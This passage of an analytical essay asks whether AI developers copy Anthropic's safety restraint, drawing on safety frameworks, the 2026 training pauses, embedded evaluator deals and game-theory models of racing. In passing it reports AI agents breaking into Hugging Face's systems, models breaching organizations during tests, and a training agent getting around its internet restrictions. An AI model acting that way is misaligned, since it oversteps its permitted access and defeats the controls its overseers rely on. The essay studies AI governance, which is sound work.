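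| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2 times | Do not release above "medium" risk; stop development at "critical" |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 6 times | Put release or development on hold, or add other protocols |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Each company decides | Do not develop or release the model |

OpenAI's framework had the same basic structure as Anthropic's: dangerous capabilities to test for, levels of risk and a rule for stopping. It was stricter in some ways, since OpenAI planned to test more often and also tracked how persuasive its models were. But it was vaguer about safeguards. Anthropic listed the security measures it would need for its next level, while OpenAI mainly stated how much risk could remain after whatever measures it chose. OpenAI labelled its framework a beta version.

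Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" in four areas, including biology and cyberattacks. Its framework was the weakest of the three. The company called it exploratory, planned to implement it fully only by early 2025, and did not specify which safeguards each capability would require. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework also let the company respond to missing safeguards with further protocols, such as more precise tests, instead of a halt.

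In Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, so the idea had spread well beyond the three leading developers. The companies also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This promise was worded as firmly as Anthropic's pledge, but each company set its own thresholds and nobody could enforce it. In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies, though xAI's was a draft.

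### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

The order of events fits the "race to the top", but it would look much the same if Anthropic had been the first to finish something several companies were already working on. In October 2023, only five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced a team to write its framework.

The companies also had a common source in METR, then called ARC Evals. Anthropic's announcement credited METR with originating the approach, and METR published its own description of responsible scaling policies a week later. If METR's ideas would have reached OpenAI and Google DeepMind anyway, Anthropic's example may have added little. But it may have helped METR persuade others by letting it point to a company that had adopted the idea.

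Governments were asking for similar things. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, seven companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit that November. A year after the White House commitments, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford reviewed what the companies said they had done and told *MIT Technology Review* that it was unclear whether they would have taken the same measures anyway (*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, 2024).

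Companies responded unevenly to these requests. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) compares how they carried out a 2023 pledge to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through. OpenAI had shared models after their launch, but it was unclear whether it had given the institute access to any before release. A government request can therefore explain why several companies made the same promise at once, but not why some kept it better than others.

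The details of the documents are better evidence of influence than their dates. Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months as it refined a model. Google DeepMind used the same three-month interval and the same measure of compute, but with a different multiple. It also cited the earlier work by Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. It is hard to believe Google DeepMind wrote its framework independently, but this evidence doesn't show which of the three influenced it most.

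Frameworks published since late 2025 are even weaker evidence of imitation, because a company that publishes one may simply be complying with the law. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union has similar requirements. Anthropic supported the California bill, and its example may still have influenced rivals indirectly if lawmakers found it easier to require something that leading companies were already doing.

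Separating these explanations would require a practice that Anthropic adopted alone, that no government or outside group was promoting, and that rivals adopted soon afterwards. The frameworks of 2023 and 2024 do not meet all three conditions.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Companies also wrote exceptions into their frameworks in case a rival was less careful, and Anthropic again did so first. Its original policy allowed it to loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, added a broader exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the overall risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the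 American government to regulate.

In its revised framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. That April, OpenAI revised its framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

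The three companies may have copied one another here, or each may have noticed the same problem, which is that a company loses customers and protects few people if it keeps a dangerous model off the market while a rival sells a similar one. But rivals can also see from these clauses that the standard may fall if any one of them ignores it.

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the central pledge to pause development whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relied instead on published safety plans and regular reports on risk.

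Anthropic's unconditional pledge to pause was the largest sacrifice it had offered as an example, because keeping it could have put the company out of the race. By the time Anthropic dropped the pledge, the other leading developers had already reserved the right to respond to less careful rivals. Its retreat resembles that of the leaders in the Bergen experiment who reduced their contributions towards what their followers gave. However, leaders in the laboratory lost real money in every round, while Anthropic never had to stop training under the pledge, so no one could see whether it would have kept its promise.

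### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to announce a pause in training in the summer of 2026. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

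On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Since those weeks came before the announcement, the two companies' pauses may have overlapped, and it is unclear which began first. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. Each company was reacting to its own accidents, so the pauses are not good evidence that one company followed the other.

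OpenAI paused again in September, on a larger scale. After an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, the company stopped all other training and evaluation in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Reuters. So OpenAI made the larger visible sacrifices that summer and autumn, but it also had the worse incidents and acted after its own safeguards had failed.

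On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and companies jointly limit the speed of AI progress, and that the United States seek similar agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to require other companies to do the same.

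Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and promised to give independent evaluators the "employee-like access" that Amodei had described. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

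Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument. He says in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* (2026) that a company unsure whether a product is safe should not release it. Both men accept that a company may hold back a product, but Amodei was asking for the larger sacrifice of developing the next model more slowly.

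### Whether the companies let evaluators in

Altman's promise is the clearest case of a rival copying Anthropic. It came within hours, used Amodei's own terms and matched a specific commitment. But Altman matched only an announcement, because Anthropic had no embedded evaluators yet either.

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, a choice that many researchers disliked. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026) reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter the same day asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture and Anthropic had run a joint business group since the previous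 December, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026).

Anthropic's agreement with METR in October came much closer to the pledge. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (Reuters, 2026) describes the terms, which Anthropic loosened during negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

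OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff see roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | OpenAI agrees a scope and a set of materials for each assessment |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; limits on which staff assessors may talk to |
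| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | Terms vary; Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's assessments are also narrow. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and a second METR project depends on an agreement about its scope. Transluce has six weeks for its work, and Apollo has four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the work but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. None of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task Amodei listed for embedded evaluators.

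The rules on talking to staff may matter most, because employees can tell an outsider where to look. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.

Employees may also be nervous. OpenAI had fired three employees in the autumn, and two of them said publicly that they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

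OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a spokesperson says the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce plans a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. OpenAI may therefore end up closer to the pledge than its first agreements suggest.

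Anthropic also falls short of it in places. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's risk report, has narrower access than METR and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has provided full employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". When OpenAI announced its assessors, it cited the accord and not Altman's promise. It was also under pressure from California, which sued it that week over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

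But the accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay and Altman's reply, and Anthropic's commitment may have influenced its terms. If so, Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI first directly and then through the government. Altman's reply was a stronger promise than the accord, but OpenAI's actions so far have been closer to the accord's terms.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to protect its models against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than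 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is about a fifth as long. He says the period may grow.

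Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models separated today's AI from a dangerous level of capability, he calculates, the waiting periods would add only 12 weeks in total. The objection is fair if the waiting period is meant to make the world safer by itself. It would do more as an example if rivals adopted it too, or if it helped persuade lawmakers that a longer wait is practical.

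Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. In its October stock market listing documents, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, although it has since paused general releases of new frontier models.

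An earlier delay may have been a larger sacrifice. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. He mentioned this loss only months afterwards, so rivals making decisions about their own models at the time could not have known how much Anthropic thought it was giving up.

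## Whether the conditions for a followed example hold among AI developers

The people in the experiments played as individuals for small sums, while AI developers are companies with investors and billions of dollars at stake. Applying the results to developers takes an argument with five premises:

- Each developer gains from its rivals' caution and loses by its own, as in a public goods game.
- The leading developer knows something its rivals don't, and its restraint is costly enough to reveal it.
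- Enough rivals will return its restraint.
- It can exclude or punish those that do not.
- Rivals can see what it did and compare it with their own conduct.

The payoffs and the visibility of the example matter in every case. Information, reciprocity and power are separate reasons to follow, so one alone might be enough.

### Whether the payoffs are those of a public goods game

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats careful development as a choice between cooperating and defecting. Suppose two developers get 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if neither is. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its rival gets 12. A selfish developer then does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so a rival's careful first move would not lead it to be careful too.

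Suppose lawsuits and lost customers cut the 12 to 8. Each developer then does best to be careful if its rival is, and the two have a coordination problem. If they choose at the same time, each has to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will be careful for being careful to make sense. If one goes first and is careful, even a selfish rival will be careful too. Askell and colleagues think these outside pressures are weaker in AI than in most industries, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is. They also expect close competition to make carelessness more tempting.

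A shared risk of disaster can create a coordination problem too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as a single rate, the effective hazard. Both firms racing is an equilibrium if this rate is no higher than

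(1 − g) × α

and both keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium if it is at least

(1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of development, α is how fast a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β is how fast they shrink as its rival's capability grows. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 1 and 0.5. With a hazard below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a slower pace. With a hazard above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms could end up racing or going slower, and both would prefer to go slower.

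In one of their examples, with a hazard of 0.9, the firm that is slightly ahead slows down. If its rival catches up and then slows too, both stay safe. If the rival never slows, the first firm has given up its lead and earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing. Going first risks little in this example, but the firm benefits only if its rival also slows. Some writers see a similar problem in competition between countries. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, call the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

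Other models are less favorable to a first mover. A developer that keeps going while a rival slows benefits from the rival's caution, like any free-rider, and also gets a better chance of winning the market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. In the main scenario, each spends half of its computing power on making models more capable, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. If all three followed a rule that almost stopped this research, the chance would fall to 6%. If only one did, the other two would cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance would be 57%.

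Putting these figures into Gan's payoff formula gives the expected earnings below, where 1 is the value of a developer that survives without winning the prize.

| What the three developers do | Each restrained developer earns | Each racing developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| All race | – | 0.48 |
| One shows restraint, two race | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| All show restraint | 1.59 | – |

The lone restrained developer loses about a fifth of its expected earnings, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. Its rivals more than double their earnings. Most of their gain comes from the lower risk, which they would also get in a public goods game, but about a quarter comes from better odds of winning. The rivals slow down a little because they now have more to lose. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, of which only about 4 come from the rivals' slowdown and the rest from the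 restrained developer's own. Gan also shows that if the prize were smaller, rivals could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

The scenario is only an illustration. Gan takes the 75% from a forecast by the AI Futures Project and assumes that developers care only about their own earnings. When the starting risk is 25%, racing still produces more risk than a common rule, but the difference is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

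How much caution a developer can afford may depend on its lead. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each team's score is its capability minus its level of precautions, which runs from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance that this goes well equals its level of precautions. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team can take precautions up to

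lead / e

where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 0.5, it can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If it chose 0.8, the second team would do better by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.5 and winning. The chance of disaster would then be slightly above 50%, so the leader's extra caution would have made everyone less safe.

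The models differ most on whether one developer's restraint lowers the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the firm that is ahead can lower it, while in Gan's, each developer contributes a third of the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a race in which a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally, whoever caused it. The harm then cancels out of each firm's decision, and firms race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. By contrast, in *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of AI competition, developers that skip safety work save money and move faster, but only they suffer if something goes wrong, so each has its own reason to be careful.

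A chatbot that gives a customer bad advice mainly hurts the company that sold it, while an AI that escapes human control could hurt everyone. The public goods game is therefore a better model for some safety measures than for others. To tell how well it fits a given measure, we would need to know whether a developer would still skip the measure if all its rivals had adopted it, how much business the developer loses with each month of delay, and how much each month reduces the risk. Companies may have estimates of the first two, but nobody has measured the third.

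### Whether restraint tells rivals anything

In the Nottingham signalling experiment, followers could learn what the project was worth only from the leader's example. Anthropic's rivals have other sources of information, since they build similar models and have had accidents of their own. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Pachocki would not need Anthropic's restraint to learn that some researchers see a danger.

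A developer may still learn something from its own unreleased models before its rivals do. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Anthropic simply announced the finding. A company doesn't need to make a sacrifice to be believed if experts can check what it found. Costly restraint matters more when outsiders can't check, such as when researchers privately judge that a model is becoming hard to control.

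Anthropic's six-week delay did not signal a newly discovered danger. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it. A rival that believes him learns instead that Anthropic has raised its standards.

The delay may also have been too small a sacrifice to show that Anthropic thinks the danger is serious. The smaller research projects that continued would make up for part of the lost time, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before the announcement. A company that thought the danger was small might accept six weeks' delay to attract staff or persuade lawmakers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called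 Amodei's legislative proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. If he is right, Anthropic would want such laws whether or not AI is dangerous, and rivals can learn little about the danger from its proposals.

Safety measures that help sell products have the same weakness when used as signals. If business customers pay more for a model that is harder to trick into leaking their data, even a selfish company would make its model harder to trick, whatever it believed about catastrophes. Its sales could still show rivals that being careful doesn't have to cost much, which is what Amodei says Anthropic set out to prove. But rivals would then copy the measure for profit, as they would any popular feature, and the first company would have sacrificed nothing. This could be a good way to spread such measures, but it doesn't help with measures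 that customers won't pay for.

A convincing signal of danger could matter a great deal, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a slower pace might become an equilibrium once firms learn that the hazard is higher than they had thought. The best evidence that restraint signals danger would be a rival's internal risk assessments from before and after a developer held something back. If the rival raised its risk estimate before it had comparable evidence of its own, it probably learned something from the developer's restraint.

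### Whether enough rivals reciprocate

To break even, a developer needs a matching rate high enough that it gains at least as much from the extra caution its example produces in rivals as it loses by being cautious itself.

Nobody can calculate that rate for AI developers as an experimenter can. A six-week delay at one company and a decision to admit evaluators at another can't be measured in a common unit. It is also unclear how much a rival's caution benefits Anthropic, or what rivals would have done without its example, since they were responding to the same accidents and governments. How much a developer loses by going first also depends on how its rivals respond. A token costs a laboratory leader the same whatever her followers do, but a delay does a developer little harm if its rivals delay too and may lose it its lead if they don't.

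In Gan's scenario, the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the two rivals will either copy a developer's restraint in full or respond as selfish companies would, the earnings in the table imply that restraint pays when the chance of copying is above about 8%. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the threshold rises to about 30%, assuming that rivals who don't copy the restraint carry on at their old speed. Both thresholds are low because a catastrophe would destroy most of what the company could hope to earn. However, selfish rivals in Gan's model would never copy the restraint in full, so rivals would need another reason to copy it, such as reciprocity or fear of punishment.

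In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played a simplified AI race in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices gave faster progress but increased a player's own risk of losing out, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind by Domingos and Han. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1, an unsafe choice moves them forward by 1.5, and whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points. A single unsafe choice is therefore enough to beat someone who always plays safe.

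Participants' unsafe choices depended on how they had started, what their opponents did, and their fear of falling behind. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their behaviour. The response to opponents' choices gives a careful first mover some hope, but the fear of falling behind suggests that a rival who is already behind may be hard to win over. The risk in the game was private, so the result may not carry over to dangers that all developers share.

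*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that holds back might avoid provoking its rivals, even if none of them copies it.

Companies have so far reciprocated mostly in words, as they did after Amodei's September essay. OpenAI had already promised in 2018 to stop competing with a careful project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with a broad range of abilities) before OpenAI did. But to keep that promise, OpenAI would have to agree that a rival was both careful and ahead.

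Better evidence would come from several cases in which one developer slowed down for a reason that didn't affect the others, such as a fault in its own data centre. Researchers could check whether rivals used less of their computing power to develop new capabilities in the following months. If the rivals slowed only when the developer chose to slow down, and not when a fault forced it to, that would be a sign of reciprocity.

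### What a developer can do to rivals that do not follow

Unlike a leader with exclusion power in a public goods experiment, Anthropic can't exclude a rival from the benefits of its caution. It could withhold its safety research from careless rivals, but this would make their models more dangerous, which it wants to avoid.

An AI developer has some influence over staff and customers. Amodei has asked new Anthropic employees to explain their decision to the companies they turned down, which gives those companies a reason to change. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may praise Anthropic's practices mainly to get hired, and so give rivals a false idea of what attracts talent. Rivals might change anyway, but the pressure would fade once they noticed that the praise was insincere. Showing that this pressure works would require an example of a company that changed a practice after losing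 recruits or customers over it.

A developer can also threaten to speed up again if its rivals don't slow down. Speeding up would hurt everyone, including the rivals that had followed, just as a leader who stops giving in a public goods experiment hurts the whole group. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a threat can sustain a slower pace as long as the risk is not too high. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreement between countries, the threat isn't credible at first if a race would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe, because a leading country that had paused would rather keep waiting than respond to a rival's breach by speeding up. The threat becomes credible after about six months, once safety research has made a race easier to survive.

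Developers could agree to punish one another for broken promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) found that, in a model of a short race, voluntary commitments led to good outcomes if peers or an institution punished developers that broke them. Punishing everyone who took risks could do harm by over-regulating. But a rival could avoid punishment for breaking a commitment by never making one. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes related work by Cimpeanu and colleagues, in which a race needed less regulation when some participants had far more connections and influence than others.

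Agreements between competitors may break antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a plan in which developers share an outside auditor and each promises to pause some work if another's model fails the auditor's tests. A court might see this as competitors agreeing to limit output. A company that pauses on its own makes no such agreement, which is a practical advantage of leading by example. Pausing because a law requires it doesn't violate antitrust law either.

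Only governments can fine a developer, block a release or require every company to wait. They can also grant limited antitrust exemptions. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei thinks companies may need these exemptions in order to cooperate on safety. Industry schemes may work better with government backing. Askell and colleagues compare the schemes of the American nuclear and chemical industries. The nuclear scheme is generally considered more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions.

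Anthropic's main way to gain power over its rivals is therefore to lobby for laws. By early December 2026, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement. If a law did pass, its drafting history might show whether Anthropic's own practices had made lawmakers more willing to require the same of other developers.

### Whether rivals can see and compare the example

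In a laboratory experiment, a follower sees exactly how many tokens the leader gave and starts with the same number the leader had. Developers can read each other's published policies, but a policy shows only what a company has promised. The measures that outsiders can check most easily also tend to cost the least.

| Practice | What it costs the leader | What rivals can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy | Mostly staff time | The text, but not whether the company follows it |
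| Admitting outside evaluators | Money and some secrecy | The terms, if published, and the evaluators' reports |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model for research | Two weeks of the model's help | Little, unless evaluators confirm it |
| Delaying the training of a new model | Possibly part of its lead | The announcement, but not the original schedule |
| Holding back a finished model | Sales and possibly part of its lead | The release date, but not how soon the company could have released it |

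If a rival copies a safety policy, that is weak evidence that it would also copy a pause. A company might publish a policy to satisfy customers or regulators and still refuse to give up a month of its lead. The followers in Bergen also responded more strongly to costly examples than to free ones. So the finding that followers match much of what a leader gives applies, if at all, to restraint that requires a sacrifice, and rivals have had few clear examples of that to copy.

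More openness could do harm if it mainly shows how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues model a race between two teams that dislike losing as much as a disaster, and for which capability matters as much as precautions. The chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. The chance is higher in the second case because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

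Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion because their firms can respond to each other over time. A firm that can hide its newest models until release can build a lead before its rival notices. When the risk is neither very low nor very high, the firms can keep to a slower pace only if the delay before a rival notices is short enough. AI developers release a series of models and can change course between them, so this account seems closer to their situation than one in which firms choose their precautions once. But developers might still speed up the race if they reveal how capable their models are without revealing how careful they have been.

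Evaluators could make examples easier to compare by recording the same things at every company, such as the share of computing power spent on new capabilities and the time between finishing a model and first using it for research. Rivals could then see how much a developer had held back, and outsiders could see whether any rival had matched it.
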